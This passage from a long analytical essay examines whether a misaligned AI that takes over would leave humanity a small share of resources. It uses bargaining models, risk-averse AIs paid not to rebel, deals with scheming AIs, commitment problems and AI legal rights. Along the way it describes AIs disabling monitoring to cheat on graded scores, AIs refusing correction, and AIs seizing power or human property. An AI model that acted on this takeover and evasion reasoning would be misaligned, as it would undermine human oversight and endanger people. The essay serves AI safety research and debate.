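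He also sees a 30% chance that the AIs have a much stronger motive, enough to give up over a thousandth of their resources, and some chance that they don't want rapid industrial growth. These possibilities raise his estimate to about 75%, leaving a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

Greenblatt also gives a 4% chance that AIs cause extinction because they actively want to kill people or do something equivalent to killing them, and about a 5% chance that the takeover itself causes extinction. Together with the risk above, these bring the total chance of extinction to about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average, so expected deaths come to about half of everyone alive.

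He later became somewhat more pessimistic. In the comments he gives a 35% chance that AIs would themselves care enough to spend at least a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. If AIs care about acausal trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome, he gives a 75% chance that trade would make them spend that much. He also raises his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity from about 25% to 35%.

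Suppose care and payment are independent motives. The chance that at least one is sufficient is then 84% if the condition attached to the 75% is certain to hold, but 59% if the condition has only a 50% chance of holding. Greenblatt agrees that the motives aren't independent, because both become less likely if kindness is rare among intelligent beings. This dependence lowers the combined chance further.

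One commenter is much more pessimistic about both routes, and gives at most about a 25% chance that an AI's own kindness would save people. The commenter might put the chance that payment would save them under 1%, if not for the possibility that the whole analysis is wrong. Greenblatt calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and thinks people should try to prevent a takeover whether it would kill 25% of humanity or 90%.

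His numbers are guesses multiplied together, but they let readers see what each argument would change. Someone persuaded by the peaches and apples argument should greatly reduce the 35% for an AI's own care, but has much less reason to reduce the 75% for trade, because an AI that always chooses the best use of its resources would still accept a good enough offer.

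## When both sides prefer a settlement to a fight

An AI that cared nothing for humans and expected no reward from aliens or simulators might still leave humans a share of the resources if it could lose a fight against them. Both sides can be better off with a guaranteed part of the resources than with a gamble on getting all of them. The humans' share would then depend on the AI being unsure that it would win.

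### What each side would accept

Suppose two sides could fight over all the resources, with the winner taking everything. One side expects to win with probability *p*, and values a share *s* at *s*^*a*, where *a* is between 0 and 1. Having everything is worth 1 and having nothing is worth 0, so fighting is worth *p* on average. Settling for a share *s* is at least as good as fighting if *s*^*a* is at least *p*, which means that *s* must be at least *p*^(1/*a*).

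If *a* is 1, returns are linear, and a side with a 50% chance of winning would settle for no less than half of the resources. If *a* is 0.1, returns diminish so steeply that 0.1% of the resources is worth half as much as all of them, so the same side would settle for 0.1%. Economists call such a side *risk-averse*, because it prefers a certain amount to a gamble that yields more on average. A side with linear returns is *risk-neutral* and considers only the average.

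The table gives the smallest share that a side would accept.

| Chance of winning | *a* = 1 | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 0.1 | *a* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 0.1% | 10^-30 |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |

Diminishing returns make a side much easier to satisfy when the outcome of a fight is uncertain, but they have far less effect when that side is almost sure to win.

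What remains could still be plenty for humans. A linear AI that was 99% sure of winning would give up 1% of the resources to avoid a fight, and 1% of the reachable galaxies is about 200 million. If its chance of losing were one in a billion, it would give up a billionth, which is roughly what Greenblatt thinks preserving Earth would require. But this assumes that a settlement would end the danger to the AI completely. If humans still had a one-in-a-billion chance of building a successful rival afterward, the AI would gain nothing by settling.

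### When only humans are easy to satisfy

In this example, a side with *a* = 0.1 is fairly easy to satisfy, a side with *a* = 1 has insatiable, linear goals, and each side has an even chance of winning. There are four cases.

| Who is easy to satisfy | Human shares that both sides would accept | Human share under Nash bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 0.1% to 99.9% | 50% |
| Only humans | 0.1% to 50% | 11% |
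| Only the AI | 50% to 99.9% | 89% |
| Neither side | exactly 50% | 50% |

The last column depends on each side's *disagreement point*, which is what it gets if the two reach no agreement, in this case the gamble. Nash bargaining, a standard rule in economics, picks the split that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement points.

If only humans are easy to satisfy, a deal is still possible, but the AI gets at least half of the resources and probably much more. Humans would lose less than this suggests, because having 11% of the resources is worth about 80% as much to them as having everything. If they were even easier to satisfy, with an *a* of 0.01, they would get only about 1%, but that would be worth over 95% as much to them as having everything.

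If neither side is easy to satisfy, they have almost nothing to gain by settling. *Convergence and Compromise*, from Forethought, reaches a similar conclusion about moral views that are linear in resources and don't discount the future. In its example, two groups both value worship but worship different gods. Either group might gain more by trading with environmentalists than with the other group, since resources devoted exclusively to one god can't also be used to worship the other.

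Two linear sides can still gain from a settlement if they want different things. One might care about rocky planets near stars while the other wants only energy, or one might want resources soon while the other is willing to wait. A patient AI could leave people the nearby resources they could use in their lifetimes and take a larger share of the distant galaxies. The same resources can also sometimes serve both sides' goals. Forethought imagines people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom agreeing to create beings that have both.

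### Losses from fighting

A fight could also destroy some of the resources. If it destroys a fraction *L*, the smallest share a side would accept falls to (1 − *L*)*p*^(1/*a*). Suppose two linear sides have even chances of winning and a fight would destroy 20% of the resources. Each would accept as little as 40%, so they could agree on any human share from 40% to 60%. This range leaves some room for overconfidence. If each side thought it had a 60% chance of winning, a fight would have to destroy at least a sixth of the resources before any split could satisfy both.

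A side with an *a* of 0.1 would hardly care about losing 20% of the prize, because its minimum would fall only from 0.1% to 0.08%. It would care more about the risk that nobody would win the war. If that risk were 10% and each side had a 45% chance of winning, its minimum would fall to about 0.03%.

The physical damage from a war might not matter much to a patient AI. A war on Earth can't destroy distant galaxies, and the AI would lose almost nothing by reaching them even ten years later. Its main reason to settle would be the chance of defeat. Humans would have much more to lose from the fighting itself, since it could kill them.

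Racing can also reduce the total, which is why MacAskill and Moorhouse advise rival countries to settle for a smaller fraction of a larger total. Suppose cooperation produced ten times as much as a race. Even a country that values resources linearly and has a 50% chance of winning would then accept any share above 5% of the larger total. A gap that large is plausible for the wealth of the next few decades, which sabotage or a badly managed race could greatly reduce. It is less plausible for the reachable universe, whose size doesn't depend on who wins, unless a race could leave nobody able to use it.

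Most people would settle for much less than a country that values resources linearly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that American guidelines for cost-benefit analysis assume a relative risk aversion of 1.4, where 0 means linear returns and 1 means logarithmic returns. If this held at every scale, a person with an even chance of winning would settle for about 5.7 times what they would have left after losing, however large the prize.

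Threats can give one side more than its chance of winning would justify. Forethought gives the example of Alice, who doesn't care about animals, threatening to mistreat them unless Bob, who does, gives her resources. An AI could similarly threaten humans with something worse than defeat, which would worsen what they could expect without a deal and make them accept less. Even if nobody gave in, the side that cared might be worse off because the other carried out its threats.

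### Paying AIs not to rebel

Developers might be able to change how risk-averse an AI is. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and MacAskill propose training AIs to have steeply diminishing returns to resources and then paying them to cooperate. A misaligned AI trained this way might prefer a reliable wage to a risky rebellion. This reverses the usual argument from abundance, because humans would hold nearly everything and the AI would accept a tiny share.

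They recommend a curve on which wealth of *w* dollars is worth 1 − e^(−α*w*). With α = 0.01, the first few hundred dollars provide nearly all the value that any amount of money could provide. Suppose the AI has a chance *p* of winning a rebellion and thinks humans will pay it with probability *q*. It then needs an offer of

−ln(1 − *p*/*q*)/α.

If *p* is 50% and *q* is 51%, this comes to about $394. If the AI were 99% sure that humans would pay, it would need only about $70. A risk-neutral AI with the same chance of winning would demand more than half the universe even if it trusted humans completely.

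An AI that discounted future payments at 10% a year would accept about ten cents a day instead of the $394. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying hundreds or thousands of times more than the minimum, partly in case they have misjudged the AI's attitude to risk and partly because AIs might deserve fair pay. They calculate that an AI with an α 10,000 times smaller would need about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which could still be affordable if its work were valuable enough.

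Too much risk aversion would cause other problems. An AI that cared almost only about certainty might steal $10 with a 99% chance of success rather than work for $394 with a 51% chance of payment. Forethought also warns that a risk-averse AI whose only goal was human welfare might drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny risk of something worse, so Thornley and MacAskill advise against combining this kind of risk aversion with a goal of simply maximising welfare.

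Payments could secure AIs' help as well as prevent a fight. In *Making deals with early schemers*, Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris (2025) suggest paying AIs to reveal that they are misaligned and to cooperate. By "early schemers" they mean AIs that conspire against their developers but are too weak to have a reasonable chance of taking over. A commenter on the proposal considers the case for such deals extremely strong if some schemers have diminishing returns to resources at the scale of the universe.

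Money might not be the best thing to offer AIs in a deal. In *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AI*, Finnveden suggests promising to help them with whatever harmless things they want in the long term. In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, the researcher Alexa Pan says that for deals to work, AIs need only act as though they can make them, although if their welfare mattered morally, that would be another reason to compensate them.

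These proposals would mainly protect humans from AIs that are not yet very powerful. Stastny and colleagues think an AI able to take over probably wouldn't accept a deal. In the LessWrong discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, a coauthor calculates that an AI with an α of 0.01 and a secure salary worth $800 in total would rebel only if its chance of success exceeded 99.97%. A superintelligence's chance might be that high.

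One commenter there thinks risk aversion could be harmful, because a risk-averse AI might wait until it was strong enough to win. A risk-neutral AI might rebel earlier and fail, giving the world a clear warning. The author replies that the early rebellion would have a real chance of succeeding, and that people might dismiss the warning anyway. The commenter still guesses that risk-averse AIs would be better overall, but worries that misaligned ones might be too cautious to accept any deal.

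### Whether training can make AIs risk-averse

Recent models, however, have been moving toward risk neutrality. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a fixed number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. GPT-4.1 was indifferent between the gamble and about 7.6 guaranteed tokens. The figure for GPT-5.1 was 9.3, and GPT-5.6 was almost exactly risk-neutral. The GPT-4.1 result corresponds to an *a* of about 0.7, so even if that model's attitude to risk held at every scale, it would need at least 38% of the universe to give up an even chance of winning all of it.

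Claude Opus 5 was an exception, as it was more risk-averse than other leading models. Its successor, Opus 5.5, often refused to choose. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that greater capability doesn't inevitably make models risk-neutral. They also caution that a model's answers about small lotteries may not predict what it would do when it could break a rule or take something of value.

Developers can't safely let an AI practise with a real opportunity to take over the world, so any training in risk aversion has to carry over from small gambles. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026), Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues trained a small open model on low-stakes choices and tested it on hypothetical ones with astronomically large prizes. It chose the safe option about 2% of the time before training and about 70% afterwards, but they say it isn't consistent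 enough to be a reliable failsafe.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) described risk aversion as part of a model's character. Statements such as "I am risk-averse" worked better than instructions for particular situations in all four models they trained, though the two Gemma models took on the character much more readily than the two Qwen models. All four also developed a stronger preference for immediate rewards, which could make deferred payments less attractive. At a discount rate of 10% a year, an AI that would accept $394 now would require about $633 if it had to wait five years.

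### Preferences that are already cheap

Some AIs might want things that developers could provide using very few resources, such as a high score from the program that grades their work. If cheating is the best way for an AI to get that score, it has a reason to hide mistakes or disable monitoring. Developers could remove this reason by giving it the score whenever they don't catch it undermining their control, perhaps with a small bonus for good work.

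Giving an AI a high score might make it more cooperative if it cared only about scores, though it might also stop trying hard. If it also wanted to make as many paperclips as possible, it would still want to do so after getting the score. Forethought therefore prefers to pay AIs in real resources, which are useful for almost any goal. Thornley and MacAskill conjecture that making an AI risk-averse about resources would also change how it valued paperclips.

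An AI whose preferences are easy to satisfy is also easy for others to bribe. According to a comment quoted in the discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, another misaligned AI or a person seeking power could offer the same reward. Risk-averse AIs might resist such offers better if they trusted their developers more than whoever offered the bribe, because a larger reward would hardly make up for a lower chance of receiving it. But an AI that wanted to be as certain as possible of its reward might eventually decide that taking control was safer than relying on its developers.

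### Doubt about winning and trust in promises

In the settlement model, humans get nothing if the AI is certain to win. When *p* is 1, *p*^(1/*a*) is 1 for any value of *a*, so even an AI with steeply diminishing returns has no reason to accept less than everything. The AI decides using its own estimate of *p*, so an overconfident AI might fight when it should settle. Forethought expects early AIs to have real doubts about winning, because an apparent opportunity to escape might be a test and monitors might be watching.

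The model also assumes that both sides keep their promises. If a side believes the other will keep its promise with probability *q*, and expects to get nothing if the promise is broken, the smallest share it would accept rises to (*p*/*q*)^(1/*a*). A side with an even chance of winning and an *a* of 0.1 would accept 0.1% if it trusted the other completely, but would want about 16% if it put the chance of the promise being kept at 60%. If *q* were below *p*, no share would be enough.

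AIs have good reasons to doubt human promises. Developers control almost everything an AI sees, and users may make false offers to get better work out of it. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying AIs consistently, making public commitments and setting up channels that nobody uses for false offers. *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that superintelligence might eventually make unbreakable contracts possible.

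Humans in a weak position could accept much less reliable promises. With a 1% chance of winning and an *a* of 0.1, they should take an offer of 0.1% of the resources even if they thought there was only a 2% chance the AI would honour it. But an AI that was growing stronger might not be able to offer even that much assurance, since it would have less reason to honour the deal each year.

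## Whether humans can hold a small share without power of their own

The fifth premise of the argument from abundance is that the human share would last, perhaps for billions of years, while AIs became far stronger than when they granted it. Bargaining theory can be used to test this premise, because it explains how the terms of a deal depend on each side's disagreement point, which is what that side would get without a deal. An AI has to offer humans a lot if they would do well without a deal, but they have to accept whatever it offers if they would otherwise end up with nothing. As an AI gets stronger, it can move humans from the first situation to the second.

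### Promises from a side that is growing stronger

States lose lives and money by fighting, so they should usually prefer to agree in advance on roughly the result a war would produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) explains why they sometimes fail to do so. One reason is the *commitment problem*, in which a party that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms. Once it is strong enough to demand better terms, it will have a reason to do so, and no higher authority can stop it.

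Suppose humans have a 60% chance of defeating an AI this year but only a 1% chance from next year on, and value each year's resources 5% less than the previous year's. Owning everything for ever is then worth 20 years' resources, so fighting now is worth 12, minus whatever humans lose in the war. If they wait, the most the AI can offer them is all of this year's resources, and from next year they can expect almost nothing. They should therefore attack now unless they would lose more than about 11 years' resources in the war. Both sides would do better with a deal that gave humans 60% for ever, but next year the AI would have no reason to keep it.

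Neither side in this example misjudges the other, and humans could fight without expecting the AI to attack. Fearon stresses that a declining side fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. The problem remains even for people with modest wants, who would settle for much less than 60%, because once an AI was certain to win without losses, it could take back a billionth as easily as 60%.

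How quickly power shifts also matters. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, considers two patient sides and a war that would destroy a fraction *L* of everything at stake. The declining side does better by attacking if its rival's chance of winning will rise by more than *L*/(1 − *L*) before they next bargain. If war would destroy 20% of the total, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough. An AI that became much more capable within a few weeks could cause a shift that large.

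A slower shift might avoid war, but humans could still lose their share. Powell describes another of Fearon's models, in which everything one side gives up makes the other stronger, but the stronger side never demands enough at once to provoke a fight. Suppose an AI's chance of winning always equals its share of the resources, and a war would do humans harm equal to a fifth of what owning everything is worth to them. At the same 5% discount rate, the model implies that the AI could take another 1% of the total every year. Humans who started with half would have 20% left after thirty years. Their chance of winning would then no longer justify the harm of a war, and the AI could take the rest at once.

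This calculation assumes that humans value every unit of resources equally. People who needed the last few percent to survive would fight harder for them, though by then they would be unlikely to win. In the model, the weaker side may still fight if a single concession would shift power sharply, as giving up a mountain pass might. Giving up the last chip factories under human control might be such a concession.

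Governments face the same problem with one another. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers whether the United States could credibly promise not to trample its adversaries if AI gave it a decisive advantage. It concludes that adversaries would be hard to convince if they were confident that the United States would gain this advantage and use it against them. If they were unsure, modest reassurance might be enough to prevent a war. Uncertainty could likewise stop humans from attacking an AI too early, but it would not protect their share once the AI became stronger.

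### Two kinds of leverage

Mohseni puts these ideas into a model of humans and a powerful AI, which uses five quantities:

- *x* is the human share of all resources.
- κ is the AI's capability, or how much of whatever it values it could produce with all the resources.
- θ is its independence from humans, or the fraction of that output it could produce without their help.
- γ is the loss humans could impose on it if the two sides failed to agree, as a fraction of the same output.
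- α is how much weight it gives to human welfare rather than its own output, from 0 to 1.

The model compares what humans get with how well off they were before AI. Bargaining guarantees them only their disagreement point, which is what they would have without a deal. This can be much lower than what they had before AI, because an AI could harm them or outbid them for land and energy. In a comment on Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes an AI that agrees not to release a pandemic if people pay it. Both sides prefer this deal to the pandemic, but people would have been better off without the AI.

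An AI that doesn't care about humans will accept a deal that leaves them better off than before only if the share of resources they need for this is smaller than (1 − θ) + γ, the AI's combined gain from human help and from avoiding the harm humans could do. Abundance makes this condition easier to meet. If humans needed a millionth of all resources and their work supplied a ten-thousandth of the AI's output, the AI could give them many times what they needed and still gain.

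Humans might not get such a deal even if one existed. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of values, setting γ to zero. In 62% of them, some division would have left both sides better off than they were without each other. But humans ended up better off in only 37%, because a strong bargainer can push them down towards their disagreement point. These percentages depend on the ranges of values Mohseni chose, so they aren't probabilities.

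Humans also compete with one another. If several groups can supply what an AI needs, it can buy from whichever asks least, and competition pushes all of them down to what they would get without a deal. Only a group that controls something the AI can't get elsewhere has leverage. In one of Mohseni's examples, an elite of 5% controls the supply of computing. The elite stays better off than before AI until the AI is 92% independent, even if the AI doesn't care about them at all. The other 95% of people need the AI to care about them a great deal long before that point.

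Once θ reaches 1, the AI gains nothing from human help. An AI that doesn't care about humans will then leave them better off than before only if the share they need is smaller than γ. For example, sheltering everyone would probably delay a patient AI's expansion by less than a month. If we count that delay as the human share, people would have to be able to delay the AI by more than a month if it refused to shelter them. They would also have to keep this ability indefinitely, even though the AI would benefit from taking it away.

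Humans have enough leverage to keep their share if they could destroy more than they need, however large the total amount of resources is. If they need one planet and could destroy the equivalent of two, it makes no difference whether the AI owns a thousand planets or a trillion. They would lose this leverage if the AI improved its defences or moved most of its industry out of their reach.

### How much care could replace leverage

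Humans without leverage have to rely on the AI's care. The model puts human welfare on a scale from 0 to 1, with the level before AI at 0.632. By leaving humans the share *x* that they need to reach that level, the AI loses κ*x* of its own output, which it weights by 1 − α, and gains 0.632 of human welfare, which it weights by α. It prefers this to leaving them nothing only if

α ≥ κ*x*/(κ*x* + 0.632).

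| Share humans need | Care needed if κ = 1 | If κ = 10^6 | If κ = 10^12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 | 0.0000016 | 0.61 | 0.9999994 |
| 10^-12 | almost 0 | 0.0000016 | 0.61 |

An AI that could dictate the terms would have to care slightly more about humans, because it would stop adding to their share as soon as it preferred to use the next unit itself. With a needed share of 10^-6 and κ of 10^6, the care needed rises from 0.61 to 0.73. These figures mean little on their own, since they depend on the units used for human welfare and the AI's output. But in any units, the care needed approaches 1 if κ*x* grows without limit.

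The answer depends on whether human needs shrink as fast as the AI's uses for resources grow. In the table, the requirement stays at 0.61 if the needed share falls a millionfold while κ rises a millionfold. Mohseni doubts that needs would keep shrinking that fast, because technology can reduce people's need for land, food and energy only so far, whereas an AI with an open-ended goal can use any amount of resources.

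This worry seems right about technology but not about growth in resources. If an AI acquires a thousand times as many resources, κ rises a thousandfold, but the share needed to meet the same human needs falls by the same factor, so κ*x* stays the same. The care needed increases only when the AI gets more out of each tonne or joule. An AI that wanted to maximize the mass of steel paperclips would soon reach a limit, since a tonne of steel makes at most a tonne of paperclips. One that wanted computation could keep improving for much longer, but thermodynamics limits that too. The care needed should therefore level off eventually, though perhaps very close to 1.

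If the AI's goals are satiable, the amount of care needed doesn't have to approach 1. Mohseni looked at cases where the AI was highly independent, had strong bargaining power and could do humans great harm. In those cases, the median amount of care needed was 0.98 if the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability, and 0.51 if it didn't.

People who also want the power to correct an AI need it to care more about them, because an AI that expects correction to interfere with its goal will otherwise refuse it. The more effective the correction, the more the AI must care. In a version of the model where people value control and consumption equally, an AI that would otherwise achieve its goal completely would need an α of at least two-thirds to accept correction that was certain to happen.

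Strong care would also solve the commitment problem, since humans could trust the AI to treat them well after it became independent. But moderate care might make the problem worse. In another of Mohseni's examples, humans can halt development before the AI becomes independent. When the AI doesn't care about humans (α = 0), they do so in 65% of the situations considered, even though both sides would prefer some other outcome. When α is 0.8, they halt in 86%, because the AI already treats them so well that they have more to lose. The figure falls to zero once α passes about 0.995. If the AI could bind itself to later terms, humans would no longer need these wasteful halts. Mohseni recommends building ways for AIs to bind themselves while humans can still refuse to continue.

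### Selection among AIs

An AI that cares about humans could still lose ground to AIs that don't. Mohseni assumes that AIs multiply in proportion to the resources they keep, so an AI that leaves humans nothing grows slightly faster than one that leaves them a fraction *x* of its resources. If monitors catch an uncaring AI with probability *q* and take away a fraction σ of its resources, uncaring AIs still spread whenever their expected loss, σ*q*, is less than *x*.

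This result is much less worrying when the share is tiny. If caring AIs left humans a billionth of their resources, an expected penalty slightly larger than that would stop uncaring ones from spreading. Even without penalties, they would spread very slowly. Suppose 1% of AIs leave humans nothing and industry doubles every year until it uses the Sun's entire output, which would take about 44 years. The uncaring AIs would grow from 1% to about 18% of the population if the others left humans 10%, but would stay at about 1% if the others left a billionth.

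If the monitors are AIs, they become less reliable as uncaring AIs spread among them. Suppose the monitors would catch 90% of offenders in a fully caring population and take half of each offender's resources. With a human share of 10%, the penalties would be too weak to stop uncaring AIs from taking over once they made up more than 78% of the population. With a human share of a billionth, this would happen only once they made up nearly the whole population.

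However, sparing humans can disadvantage an AI more than the size of their share suggests, because even a short pause to build shelters lets its rivals get ahead. An uncaring AI might also attack humans directly instead of waiting to outgrow the AIs that protect them. This model doesn't cover such an attack.

AIs that all care somewhat about humans may also leave the giving to one another, because whatever one AI gives to humans satisfies the others too. In Mohseni's model, the AIs that care most give the most and grow the slowest. If even one AI with resources cares too little, the human share eventually falls to or below the amount that would restore humans' earlier welfare.

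Selection can also favour helpful AIs. Lo and Zhao point out in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) that many copies of a model share the same software and data centres, so a single failure can disable all of them. If humans first restore the copies that have helped them, helping people makes a copy more likely to survive such a failure.

Suppose that, in their model, such a failure happens in 2% of training cycles and helping humans takes 10% of a copy's resources. If AIs can't restore themselves and humans always judge correctly which copies were helpful, selection favours helping 20% of the time. If humans judge correctly less than about 86% of the time, selection favours no help at all. Even with perfect judgement, it favours no help once AIs can restore themselves about a fifth as well as humans can.

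A tiny human share would make this insurance last much longer. By the same formula, if helping humans took only a billionth of a copy's resources, selection would favour it even when AIs were a million times better than humans at restoring themselves. But Lo and Zhao warn that a growing AI population would spread limited human help across more copies, and that people might stop making the effort to judge AIs if everyone shared the benefits. The insurance ends once humans have nothing useful to offer.

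### An AI that lives off human output

Thompson reaches more optimistic results by assuming that the AI still wants something humans produce. Suppose people can neither punish it nor escape. The AI could seize $100 billion of output this year but would get only $10 billion in each later year, because people would stop producing more than they needed to live. If it taxed them instead, it would get $40 billion every year. Taxing is better for the AI if it values next year's income at two-thirds or more of this year's:

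(100 − 40)/(100 − 10) = 2/3.

Even a fairly impatient AI would therefore leave people much of what they made. It might also bind itself to a fixed tax rate, because people would produce more if they trusted it. Some researchers propose making AIs short-sighted so that they have less reason to seek power. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because a short-sighted AI has more reason to take everything at once.

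People have some leverage even against an AI that will deal with them only once. The AI can't steal goods that don't exist yet, so people can produce just enough for themselves and demand payment in advance for anything more. The AI will pay if it values the later delivery more than what it could otherwise do with its time.

All of this depends on human labour being a good use of the resources people consume, and Thompson relies on comparative advantage for this. But suppose machines could use the same land and energy to produce $200 billion a year for the AI. The AI would then lose $160 billion a year by taxing humans instead of replacing them. A patient AI would have a stronger reason to replace them, because it would give more weight to the output lost in later years.

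Thompson expects a self-sufficient AI to have little reason to steal, though it might still harm people through pollution or other side effects. People could then pay it to stop. But it's unclear what they could pay with if the AI could already make or take everything it wanted.

### Whether a small share is safer

Barnett argues that as AIs come to run the economy, harming humans becomes easier but less important. People with little power would rarely be in an AI's way, just as hunter-gatherers almost never interfere with the plans of people elsewhere. Humans often kill wild animals as a side effect of activities such as clearing forests, but Barnett expects AIs to treat people better because people can negotiate and might enhance themselves to keep up. AIs might also protect weaker agents because each of them could one day be much weaker than its successors.

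Byrnes replies that human norms last partly because nearly everyone wants to follow them. AIs without that motive would obey a rule only while someone enforced it, and might agree among themselves to drop it. As humans had less to offer and war became less risky for the AIs, the AIs would offer humans worse terms. Eventually they might offer only a painless death in return for not resisting.

Mohseni accepts Barnett's argument for an AI that can get everything it wants without taking what humans have. An AI with insatiable goals can never get everything it wants, but whether it would take humans' small share also depends on how much it would lose by taking it. Thompson observes that stealing next to nothing may not be worth the energy and attention. Still, a share that is tiny compared with the AI's wealth can be worth much more than the effort of seizing it.

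A small share also provides less to fight with, and the damage a force can do often shrinks faster than its size. If damage shrank only in proportion, a small share would be no harder to protect than a large one, because a billionth as much damage would be enough to protect a billionth as much property. But in a classic model by the engineer Frederick Lanchester, where every unit can fire at every enemy unit and the two sides' units are equally good, a force with a small fraction *x* of its enemy's numbers destroys only about *x*²/2 of the enemy before it is wiped out. In this model, humans with a billionth of the AI's forces would destroy about half a billionth of a billionth of those forces, while the AI would increase its property by a billionth.

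Humans might do better with a threat that didn't depend on their wealth, such as the ability to build a rival superintelligence. Even a small chance of a successful rival could be worse for a patient AI than giving up a billionth of its resources. But a threat this serious could provoke an attack. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't help, because the victim can't retaliate later.

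Peace between humans and AI can last without outside enforcement only if their combined losses from a war would exceed what either side could gain by striking first instead of being struck first. Suppose an AI would have a 99% chance of winning if it attacked first and a 60% chance if humans did. For peace to last, the combined losses would then have to exceed 39% of everything at stake. Humans could reduce the danger by making their means of retaliation hard to destroy in a surprise attack, for example by spreading them across many places.

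Powell gives another reason to attack: guarding against an enemy forever can take more resources than eliminating it. This would matter little to a superintelligence if the humans were disarmed, since watching them closely would take very little of its energy. It would have the least reason to attack people who kept no weapons or chip factories and accepted constant supervision, but those people could do nothing to stop it if it later found another use for their land.

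## Law, property and historical precedents for weak owners

Few people could defend what they own by force. A retired person with a house and some savings keeps them because the police, the courts and most other citizens would oppose anyone who tried to take them. Humans might likewise keep a share of cosmic resources after AIs no longer needed their work or feared their weapons, provided AIs lived under laws that also covered humans.

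### Why AIs might respect human savings

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Robin Hanson compares living among vastly more capable robots to retiring in a foreign country. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly want low prices and law-abiding neighbours, whatever those neighbours value. If robots used the same law among themselves as with humans, people could live on their savings in "a comfortable if not central place". He adds in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that interest rates have long been high, so modest savings could support many descendants if property rights stayed secure.

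AIs would still need a reason not to make an exception for human property. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson proposes enforcing retirement and inheritance contracts so consistently that breaking them would threaten contracts in general. Abundance strengthens this argument. Suppose reliable contracts account for a tenth of what AIs produce, and humans own a billionth of everything. AIs would expect to lose more than they gained by seizing the human share if doing so raised the risk of contract law collapsing by more than one in 100 million.

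The LessWrong post *Might law save us from uncaring AI* describes law as a commitment by a large majority to side with whoever is under attack. AIs that wanted to rob humans would have to recruit a majority, weighted by power, before anyone reported them. Each recruit would also have to consider that the majority might rob another minority next. Neither obstacle depends on empathy, so both could restrain AIs that cared nothing for humans. But they work only if many AIs have similar power. Three AIs that together matched all the others could conspire much more easily, and one stronger than all the rest combined wouldn't need allies.

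A clear line between humans and AIs is also dangerous. If every AI expected the others to treat humans as a special case, AIs could seize human property without planning it in secret or fearing for their own property. The post therefore recommends many kinds of AIs and human-machine mixtures, trade and friendship between humans and AIs, and the same laws for everyone. This advice conflicts with proposals to protect humans by setting them apart, for example by reserving Earth for them or giving them their own legislature.

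Laws that apply equally to humans and AIs could also ruin humans, even if everyone obeyed them. A commenter on *Chalmers Reply #2* imagines 100 trillion AIs voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal. They would subsidise the people already alive, but anyone born later would have to buy oxygen at the market price.

### Legal rights for AIs

An AI that can't own anything has little reason to support property law. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2024) propose letting AIs make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, as corporations can. Humans and AIs could then make many small trades, which together would benefit each side more than a war would. Without such rights, an AI whose goals conflicted with its owners' would expect them to shut it down or change its goals, so it would have a reason to disable them first. In a commentary for LawAI,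 Salib and Goldstein point out that nation-states, which are also powerful and non-human, already have rights of this kind.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) think that rights can influence moderately powerful AIs, but they concede in the final version of the article that rights probably can't influence "high-power" AIs that could reliably overpower humanity. Such AIs "may simply not need anything from humans" and may risk nothing by attacking. They add that even a superintelligence might fall outside this group if comparative advantage kept human work valuable to it. However, comparative advantage did not keep horses' work valuable once engines could replace it.

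*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further, proposing that AIs have inalienable ownership of their weights (the numbers that store what they have learned) and of the computers they need. It predicts that several distinct AIs will develop in different countries, and that each AI will value the law as protection against the others. This would give them the motive that Hanson's argument requires. The paper also claims that secure rights would prevent any single AI from trying to dominate the rest, but this is too strong, because an AI that was confident of winning might still prefer conquest.

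Property rights would let AIs save and invest, which might shrink the human share of resources while making that share safer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* sees a case for giving digital people property and contract rights, because these would give them alternatives to violence and deception. It also warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses a possible compromise in which humans own the companies that AIs work for and pay the AIs by letting them use some company assets for their own goals.

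### States that no longer need people

Laws need someone to enforce them, and today that is usually a state. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors and summarised by Mohseni, argues that states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human labour and thought. Automation would end this reliance. A government that needs people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials has to keep many of them reasonably content. If AIs filled all three roles, the government could neglect its people without losing revenue or security.

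*How to Count AIs* replies that humans would still be able to vote, elect representatives, regulate AI and redistribute its profits. This works as long as governments respect election results and AIs obey governments. Fernando Borretti, in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, expects neither to last. He imagines an economy in which AIs do all the work, a few rich people own the companies, and the state enforces their ownership. In a war, the state could take over the companies by changing some names in a database.

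Seizing property today often hurts a government later, because people work and invest less when they fear losing the results. Borretti points out that obedient AIs would keep working for the new owner, so this penalty would disappear. He expects the humans in government to lose control next. They need sleep and know far less than their AIs, so states that let AIs decide would defeat states that waited for humans.

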